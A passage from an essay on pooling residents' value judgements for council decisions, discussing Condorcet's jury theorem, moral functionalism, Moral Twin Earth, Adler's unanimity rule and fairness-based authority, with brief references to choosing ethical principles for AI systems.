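The method compares priorities only by the scores they produce, so it gives no basis for preferring either row, even though liberalism comes first in one and religiosity in the other. The reported ranking of values is therefore arbitrary. Some of the differences in the simulations, where there were sometimes many more values than actions, may be arbitrary too.

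Nor do the tests cover Ana and Ben, because they don't share any links. For people like them, a council can match the average score exactly with simple algebra. It takes the mean of people's priorities as before, but weights each person's rating by the priority wᵢ(v) that they give the value:

y(v, a) = Σᵢ wᵢ(v) xᵢ(v, a) ÷ Σᵢ wᵢ(v)

The pooled score is then always the average of the individual scores, so it can't be negative if everyone scores a measure positively. For Ana and Ben, both pooled ratings become +0.8, and the council closes the street. The drawback is that people who give a value no priority have no say in which measures promote or demote it, even if they have relevant expertise, as traffic engineers do.

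Pooling scores to match people's individual scores can still produce a decision that most of them would reject. Suppose the council can afford either street lighting or patrols. Two residents score lighting 0.50 and patrols 0.45, and a third scores lighting 0.10 and patrols 0.90. The average score is higher for patrols (0.60 against 0.37), but two of the three residents would fund lighting. A method that counted how many residents' decisions differed from the pooled decision would choose lighting, regardless of how strongly the third resident feels.

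### An interpretation that no longer describes anyone

A council that chooses its pooled ratings for the decision they produce should be careful about how it describes them. Ratings of +0.8 for both safety and trade would suggest that the town thinks closing the high street is good for both, which nobody in the town believes. Ana expects ruined shops and Ben expects accidents in the side streets. The new ratings hide both warnings, which are what the council most needs to investigate. The plain means of −0.1 led to the wrong decision by both residents' standards, but publishing them with the spread of ratings would at least have revealed the dispute.

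The council could also have chosen other new ratings, because any pair that averages +0.8, such as +1 for safety and +0.6 for trade, gives the same score. Residents who thought the trade figure was wrong couldn't correct it by pointing to what people believe, because the council didn't base it on that.

Values fitted to past decisions are also unreliable for new ones. Suppose a proposal to fund church schools rates +1 for religiosity, −1 for liberalism and 0 for the other two values. The priorities that Abia Alonso reports give it a score of −0.08, while the equally good set gives it +0.11. Both sets fit all the data the method used on divorce and parenthood, but they lead to opposite decisions about schools. If the council only wanted to decide about divorce and parenthood, it could have pooled people's scores for them directly, without estimating any shared values. Shared values are most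 useful for questions that nobody has voted on yet, and to decide those questions the council needs to know what people actually think.

It could therefore keep two separate records, a survey of residents' links and priorities and a stated rule for making the decision. When the survey and the decision conflict, as they do for the high street, residents can then see the conflict and ask about the reason for it.

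## Whether a majority can settle what a value requires

Suppose the town's survey finds that 600 of 1,000 residents think gun licensing promotes security and 400 think licensing demotes it. An official announces that licensing promotes security when security is correctly interpreted. He might mean that the 600 are right about security, that people in the town use the word "security" this way, or that the council is entitled to act on the majority's view, whoever is right.

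Each claim needs its own defence, because any of them can be true when the others are false. A council can be entitled to pass a law that rests on a mistake, and a survey can accurately show what a word means to a town's residents even if they are badly misinformed about crime.

### How a majority can be more reliable than its members

The French mathematician Condorcet published the best-known argument that majorities find the truth in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and each of an odd number of people independently picks the correct one with probability p. As the group grows, the probability that the majority is correct rises towards 1 if p is above ½ and falls towards 0 if p is below ½.

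| Number of people | p = 0.4 | p = 0.51 | p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 51% | 60% |
| 11 | 25% | 53% | 75% |
| 101 | 2% | 58% | 98% |
| 1,001 | under 0.01% | 74% | over 99.99% |

Adding two people to the group shows why size helps. They can change the result only if the two sides were one vote apart and both newcomers vote with the losing side. When the sides are one vote apart, the majority is right with probability p, so the newcomers correct a wrong majority with probability (1 − p)p² and overturn a right one with probability p(1 − p)². With p = 0.6 these probabilities are 0.144 and 0.096, so the newcomers help more often than they do harm. With p = 0.4 the probabilities swap, and the newcomers do harm more often than they help.

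Link judgements are often ratings rather than yes-or-no answers, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) also describes versions of the result for ratings. If people choose between "promotes", "demotes" and "neither", the most popular answer in a very large group is almost certain to be right as long as each person is more likely to choose the right answer than either wrong one. For example, a 40 per cent chance of choosing the right answer is enough if each wrong answer has a 30 per cent chance.

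The mean of many independent ratings approaches the right rating if people's errors cancel out on average. On a scale with a few fixed grades, the median is reliable only if each person has less than a 50 per cent chance of rating too high and less than a 50 per cent chance of rating too low. Suppose the right rating of patrols for security is 0, and each resident has a 20 per cent chance of giving it, a 45 per cent chance of going too high and a 35 per cent chance of going too low. The median of a large group will then almost certainly be 0. But if the right rating is +1, the highest grade, every mistake is too low. The mean will then be too low if anyone makes a mistake, and the median will be reliable only if each resident has more than a 50 per cent chance of answering +1.

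### Shared evidence about what an action causes

These theorems best suit the factual part of a link judgement, because licensing either would or would not reduce shootings in the town, whatever the residents think. The theorems also assume that residents judge independently of one another, which is doubtful.

People's errors can be correlated even when they vote in secret. Residents who have never met may read the same newspaper and be misled by the same wrong crime figures. Suppose that on 80 per cent of questions about crime the public evidence points to the right answer, and each resident then has a 70 per cent chance of being right. On the other 20 per cent the evidence is misleading, and the chance falls to 30 per cent. Each resident is right 62 per cent of the time overall. If their errors were independent, a majority of 101 residents would be right more than 99 per cent of the time.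 But because the majority nearly always follows the evidence, it would be right only about 80 per cent of the time, and a larger group would do no better.

*A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* criticizes Condorcet's assumptions as applied to courtrooms. Jurors' votes all depend on the same evidence, so a larger jury adds more interpretations of it but no new evidence.

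Dietrich (2008), in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, explains why this problem is hard to avoid. If we consider a single question and hold all the shared evidence fixed, people's remaining errors may well be independent, since they come from things like one person sleeping badly and another misreading a table. But then nobody can tell whether each person is more likely to be right than wrong, because that depends on whether the evidence is misleading, which we could know only if we already knew the answer. If we instead consider questions of a certain kind in general, it is plausible that people are right more often than wrong, but their errors on any one question tend to be correlated. An argument for trusting the majority can look convincing if it defends competence by considering questions in general and independence by considering a single question.

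A council can roughly estimate how far to trust residents on factual questions by asking them about past measures whose effects are on record. If the majority was right about 16 measures out of 20, then 80 per cent is a sensible first guess at its chance of being right about the next similar measure, and a majority of 900 is not much better evidence than a majority of 600. Gun licensing may not be similar, because party loyalty could affect people's beliefs about it more than their beliefs about street lighting.

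Agreement among many residents is stronger evidence when they know different things. Farmers know how long the police take to arrive, and nurses know how gunshot injuries happen. If each group judges from its own experience, their combined answers draw on more evidence than any single resident has.

### No answer key for what counts as security

Suppose everyone accepts that licensing would prevent two shootings a year and leave some farmhouses without a gun. Residents would still have to judge whether the town would be more secure. That depends partly on whether being able to defend oneself is part of security, and they can't learn that from crime figures.

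It is doubtful whether a question about what a value requires has a correct answer. In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann call the assumption that there is a correct answer the main metaphysical assumption behind jury theorems. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theorems don't require moral facts that are independent of all human opinion. A standard that a society constructed earlier would be enough, as long as it existed before the vote and doesn't depend on the result. This excludes the view that the majority's answer is correct because the majority chose it, since the majority could then never be wrong and there would be no accuracy to measure.

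Even if there is a correct answer, the count doesn't show which side has it. One would expect a split of 600 to 400 if licensing promotes security and each resident has a 60 per cent chance of judging correctly, but also if licensing demotes security and each has a 40 per cent chance. Past records might help to show which case is more likely for burglary, but there are no such records for what counts as security.

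Gabriel notes that people have often accepted serious injustices as normal, and that people today may be making similar errors. When a whole society shares an upbringing that hides an injustice, the chance p that a person judges correctly can be far below ½, and asking more people then makes the majority less likely to be right.

Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, adds that the appeal to wise crowds can easily become circular. Claiming that many people's combined views give better results than one person's requires a standard of "better". The claim is empty if that standard is the combined view itself, and if the standard comes from elsewhere, whoever uses it has already taken an ethical position without consulting the crowd.

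The theorems also require everyone to answer the same question. Hawthorne argues in *Voting in Search of the Public Good* that the purpose of a ballot is, at least sometimes, to identify the policy that best promotes the public good. Ana might report whether licensing would promote the town's security, while Ben reports whether it would make him safer. If all residents answered Ben's question, the count could show whether licensing would make most of them safer. But that would not show that licensing promotes the town's security, since it might make 600 people slightly safer and 400 much less safe.

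Other people's judgements can still give Ana a reason to reconsider. If neighbours who know the same facts and have thought carefully reach the opposite view, she may have missed something. How carefully and independently they thought matters more than how many of them there are.

### Shared use and what value words mean

A survey is much better evidence of what a word means in a community. Words get their meanings from how people use them, so Ben can't make "security" mean "entertainment" by deciding that it does. Speakers are also fairly reliable about their own language. How they use a word is a fact before anyone counts their answers, so the jury theorems can apply to it.

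The philosopher Frank Jackson developed a theory of this kind for moral words, called moral functionalism, in work with Philip Pettit and in his book *From Metaphysics to Ethics* (1998). It starts from the beliefs about morality that ordinary people share. These include beliefs about which situations call for which moral words, how moral ideas relate to one another, and how moral judgements motivate people. Together they form a network, and each moral word refers to whatever property best fits its place in that network.

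For security, the network might include the beliefs that burglary reduces security, that security can conflict with freedom, and that people who care about security lock their doors. Some link judgements would then be part of the meaning of the word "security". If someone sincerely said that frequent burglaries promote security, we would suspect that he didn't understand the word.

This supports links that nearly everyone accepts, but nobody needs a pooling rule to find those. A split of 600 to 400 over licensing shows that neither answer is part of what people share. If the official wants to report how the town uses "security", he should say either that the town's use leaves the question open or that the town uses the word in two ways.

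### Two communities that use a word differently

The philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons raise a more general difficulty with a thought experiment adapted from Hilary Putnam's story of Twin Earth. Twin Earth is a planet like ours except that the liquid in its lakes is a different chemical, XYZ. When the inhabitants of Twin Earth say that "water" is XYZ, they don't contradict chemists on Earth, because they are talking about something else.

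On Horgan and Timmons's Moral Twin Earth, people use "right" as we do, to praise actions and decide what to do. But their use of the word follows a theory about duties, while ours is supposed to follow a theory about consequences. If each community's use fixed what its word refers to, then an Earthling who called a lie right and a Twin Earthling who called it wrong would be talking about different things, as chemists on Earth and Putnam's Twin Earth are when they say "water". Horgan and Timmons think this is wrong, because the two seem to disagree about whether to lie. They first used the story against the theory that moral words refer to whatever properties causally regulate their use, and later against Jackson's theory.

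The example of the planets also works with two towns. Suppose nearly everyone in one town counts gun licensing as promoting security, and nearly everyone in the other counts it as demoting security. If the towns' councils met to write a common gun law, they would certainly argue, though they would have nothing to argue about if local use settled the matter.

Jackson can reply that the relevant network is the one that would remain after people had debated and reflected, which he calls mature folk morality, rather than today's. Two communities might reach the same one. Janice Dowell has argued that our intuitions about what words mean in an imaginary language are poor evidence of what they mean. David Plunkett and Tim Sundell point out that people can disagree even when they give a word different meanings. They may be arguing about how to use the word, because its use has consequences. For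 example, if the law protects whatever counts as security, each council has a practical reason to want its own use adopted.

Plunkett and Sundell's reply seems the most plausible for the gun debate, but it doesn't help the official. If the councils are really arguing about how they ought to use the word "security", a report of how people use it now can't settle the argument.

The thought experiment is also more convincing for some values than for others. "Right" has little content apart from its role in guiding action, while "security" has a lot of descriptive content. Two towns could easily use "security" for different things, such as police protection and the ability to protect oneself, and stop disagreeing once they noticed this. This is less likely with "fairness", which people use to say how they think others should treat them.

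Gallie's essentially contested concepts raise a similar problem within one community. If people never stop disputing what a word covers, the dispute is part of how they use it, and an accurate survey would report the dispute. Gallie thought such disputes could be valuable because they may push the rivals to develop better versions of what they all admire. Security may not belong on his list, which included art and democracy, but counting people's judgements wouldn't end a dispute of this kind. A council can define "security" for one licensing law, but it would be choosing a definition rather than discovering one.

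### Reformers and idealised opinion

If how most people currently use a value word fixed what the value requires, anyone who challenged the majority would be wrong by definition. In 1896, in *Plessy v. Ferguson*, the United States Supreme Court ruled by seven votes to one that a law requiring separate railway carriages for black and white passengers did not deny anyone the equal protection of the laws. Justice John Marshall Harlan dissented. Suppose that most voters shared the Court's understanding of equality. Harlan would then have misunderstood the word, and segregation would have begun to violate equality only when enough people changed their minds. It is far more natural to say that the majority was wrong in 1896 and that people later recognised this.

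A defender of shared use can reply that the network contains general beliefs as well as particular links. Many people who accepted segregation also believed that equality rules out marking one group as inferior. Harlan could appeal to that belief, and his use of "equality" may have fitted the whole network better than the majority's did. This reply allows a reformer to be right when most people disagree, but it also means that counting judgements can't settle what a value requires, since a link that most people accept can be a mistake by their own standards.

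A more ambitious reply appeals to what people would think under better conditions, as several philosophical theories do to explain moral facts. In 1952, Roderick Firth suggested that an act is right if any ideal observer would approve of it. Such an observer knows all the non-moral facts, can imagine everything vividly, and is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent. Michael Smith explains reasons for action by what everyone would want if they were fully rational. On theories like these, a reformer can be right while everyone around her disagrees, because the people who disagree don't meet the conditions.

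Idealised people might still disagree, however, and then something must determine what the moral facts are. In *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, Adler (2016) examines this problem using social choice theory. He imagines rational, well-informed and impartial advisers who rank options by moral goodness, and he looks for a rule that turns their rankings into a single moral ranking. The rule must respect the advisers' agreement, treat them all alike, and compare any two options using only the advisers' rankings of those two. The moral ranking must be transitive, so that if patrols are better than lighting and lighting is better than cameras, patrols are better than cameras, but it may leave some options uncompared.

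Majority vote doesn't satisfy these conditions if the advisers can hold any combination of rankings. If three advisers ranked patrols, lighting and cameras in the rotating pattern described earlier, majority vote would make each option morally better than one of the others and morally worse than the other. When there are more than two options, only one rule satisfies the conditions for every combination of rankings, which Adler calls the Unanimity Rule. Under this rule, one option is at least as good as another only if every adviser ranks it at least as high. If one adviser prefers patrols to lighting and another prefers lighting to patrols, neither measure is better, and they aren't equally good either.

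Majority vote might work if idealised advisers could never hold certain combinations of rankings. Adler finds that it still fails if the same pattern of rankings must always give the same result, whatever the options are, and the rule meets one further mild condition. He also discusses dropping some of the conditions, so his argument doesn't rule out every alternative to unanimity.

Suppose we apply this to links. If fully informed versions of Ana and Ben would still disagree about licensing, the Unanimity Rule does not settle whether licensing is better or worse for security than leaving the law alone. Neither would be mistaken, however many people agreed with Ana. If their fully informed versions would agree, there is a fact about security, but one adviser's ranking would be enough to establish it, so a count would add nothing. In both cases, the survey counts the opinions of actual residents,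 which are at most a clue to what they would think if they were better informed.

Adler thinks the advisers should be treated equally because their preferences make the moral facts what they are. If their preferences were only evidence of facts that exist independently, some advisers might be better judges than others, and equal weights would be unwarranted. A council that defends its pooled rating as probably true therefore needs a separate reason to count a careless resident's rating as much as a careful one's.

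### Acting on a view without calling it true

Fairness could be that reason. The council has to decide about licensing even if nobody can show who is right about security, and a decision can bind people without being correct. For example, if a court acquits a defendant after a fair trial, the police must release him even if he committed the crime.

Gabriel argues that the main task in choosing principles for AI is to find fair ones rather than true ones. He draws on John Rawls's observation that reasonable people disagree about values and that evidence and argument can't be relied on to resolve their disagreement. Even someone who had found the true moral theory would be imposing it on others if she simply put it into effect. Gabriel gives several reasons for voting on such questions: more people tend to live under rules they endorsed, each person's vote counts equally, and a vote can make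 a principle binding because people have actively endorsed it.

The philosopher David Estlund thinks fairness alone isn't enough. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he points out that a coin toss is also fair to both sides, yet few people would accept it as a way of making laws. He argues that a procedure has authority if people with any reasonable point of view could accept that it tends to do better than chance. This is a much weaker claim than Condorcet's conclusion, and Estlund doesn't rely on the jury theorem to support it. Those who lose the vote can go on believing the result is wrong and still have a duty to comply.

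Experts might do much better than chance, so the council needs a reason not to leave the decision to them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Estlund accepts that some people judge better than others. But he argues that people excluded from a decision are owed reasons for being ruled by others, and that nobody can identify the better judges beyond reasonable doubt. This answer works best for the evaluative part of a link. On how licensing affects shootings, the council could ask criminologists for evidence and let residents decide what to make of it.

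These arguments support voting, but they may not fully extend to pooling. Gabriel distinguishes continuously adding up people's preferences from a democratic process of voting and discussion, and people endorse something only in the democratic process. A resident who rated licensing −0.6 in a questionnaire did not agree to let the average become policy, and may not have known that anyone would use it that way. The people whose written reasons became matrices in the Dutch consultation agreed to even less. A council could make up for this by asking residents, or their elected representatives, to approve the pooling rule and its use before the survey.

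### Choices that come before the count

Baum says that anyone combining people's views must first decide whose views count (standing), how to find out what those views are (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation). He writes about designers who want an AI system to follow society's ethical views, but notes that the same decisions arise wherever people combine opinions.

The choice of whose judgements to count can by itself reverse the result on gun licensing. Suppose 500 people live on farms just outside the town boundary and regularly come into town, where the licensing law would apply to them. If 400 of them think licensing demotes security, including them turns a majority of 600 to 400 in favour into one of 800 to 700 against. Baum mentions groups that are harder to include, such as children and future generations. About a quarter of the world's population is under 15, and people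 not yet born can't be surveyed.

A vote can't make these decisions from the start, because someone must first decide who votes. When women first gained the vote in the United States, men voted to give it to them. Baum concludes that combining people's views still requires taking an ethical position, which weakens the case for combining them and strengthens the case for choosing an ethical view directly.

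His first point is convincing, but his conclusion goes too far. An official who decides that farmers may take part makes a contestable choice, but a much smaller one than deciding for everybody what security requires. Choices about procedure are also easier to defend to both sides, at least if the council makes them before anyone knows which result they will produce. Gabriel takes a similar attitude, citing the economist Amartya Sen's view that there is probably no perfect way to combine people's values.

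Someone who wants a particular result can still change the opinions, or the people, that go into the count. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's summary of a later paper by Baum, gives fertility policy and genocide as extreme examples. It also says that some ways of influencing the result are good, and that it takes ethical judgement to tell them from the bad ones. A school that teaches children to read crime statistics and a party that spreads false ones may both change the majority's view of licensing, and nobody could tell from the new count alone which of them had changed it.

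### What the council owes to people who lose

If a fair procedure gives the council authority without showing that the losers are wrong, the council can't treat them as simply mistaken. It owes them, first, protection from things no majority may do. Gabriel describes rights as claims that individuals have against collectives and that can't easily be added up. If 900 residents thought security required searching every house on Ben's street without a warrant, their number would not justify the searches.

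Rights need interpreting too. Ben may say that owning a gun to defend his home is a right, and the US Supreme Court agreed by five votes to four in *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008). Leaving the question to judges can still protect minorities, because judges have to give reasons and don't face the same pressure from voters, but judges also decide by majority. Gabriel suggests looking for rights that people from many traditions already accept for different reasons, such as protection from physical violence. A right to own a gun doesn't have that kind of support across countries, though a right to a fair hearing before losing a licence might.

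The council should also record the losing side's reasons, along with its numbers. Harlan's dissent didn't change the ruling in 1896, but it gave later opponents of segregation an argument from the Court's own records. Ben's supporters could write their own statement for publication beside the law. It should separate what they predict, such as more burglaries on farms, from what they value, such as not having to depend on the police. Otherwise, if burglaries later fall, people may assume that this answers both objections.

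The record is most useful if the council has to revisit the decision. It could set a review date three years ahead and say beforehand which results would count against the law. If burglaries on farms double, Ben's side will have been right about one of the law's effects, and the council can change the law without asking anyone to change their idea of security. The disagreement about what security means needs a new discussion and perhaps a new vote, since no result can prove either side right. Regular reviews also make it easier to notice when the same people lose every time. Gabriel argues that voting lets more people live under rules they endorse, but residents who have never been in the majority get little of that benefit.

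Some people's disagreement may never be recorded. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker describes groups who can't make sense of an important part of their experience because their society has no shared words for it. She calls this hermeneutical injustice and thinks it happens when a group has had too little part in creating the ideas everyone uses. One of her examples is Carmita Wood, who left her job at Cornell University in the 1970s because a professor kept molesting her. When she applied for unemployment benefit, she had no accepted name for what had happened and gave personal reasons for leaving, and the authorities rejected her claim. The women who organised around her case later chose the term "sexual harassment".

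A survey of link judgements at Cornell a few years earlier could easily have missed the problem. Its list of actions that affect security at work would probably have included theft and faulty wiring. If it had no item for what Wood had experienced, her matrix might have looked like everyone else's, and any test for disagreement would have found none. Giving her a larger weight would not have helped, because a weight applies only to the answers that the form allows.

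Researchers can reduce this risk by asking people to describe situations in their own words before fixing the list, and by letting groups with a common experience meet separately first. Separate meetings can make a group's views more extreme, as the Colorado experiment found, but Wood's case suggests that they can also give people words they didn't have before. Shortening the list later also needs care. In the Dutch consultation, the researchers left out the 13 values that came up least often. This made their statistics more reliable, but a value may be rare because people have no familiar word for it. Before the researchers dropped those values, the municipality could have interviewed some of the people who mentioned them.
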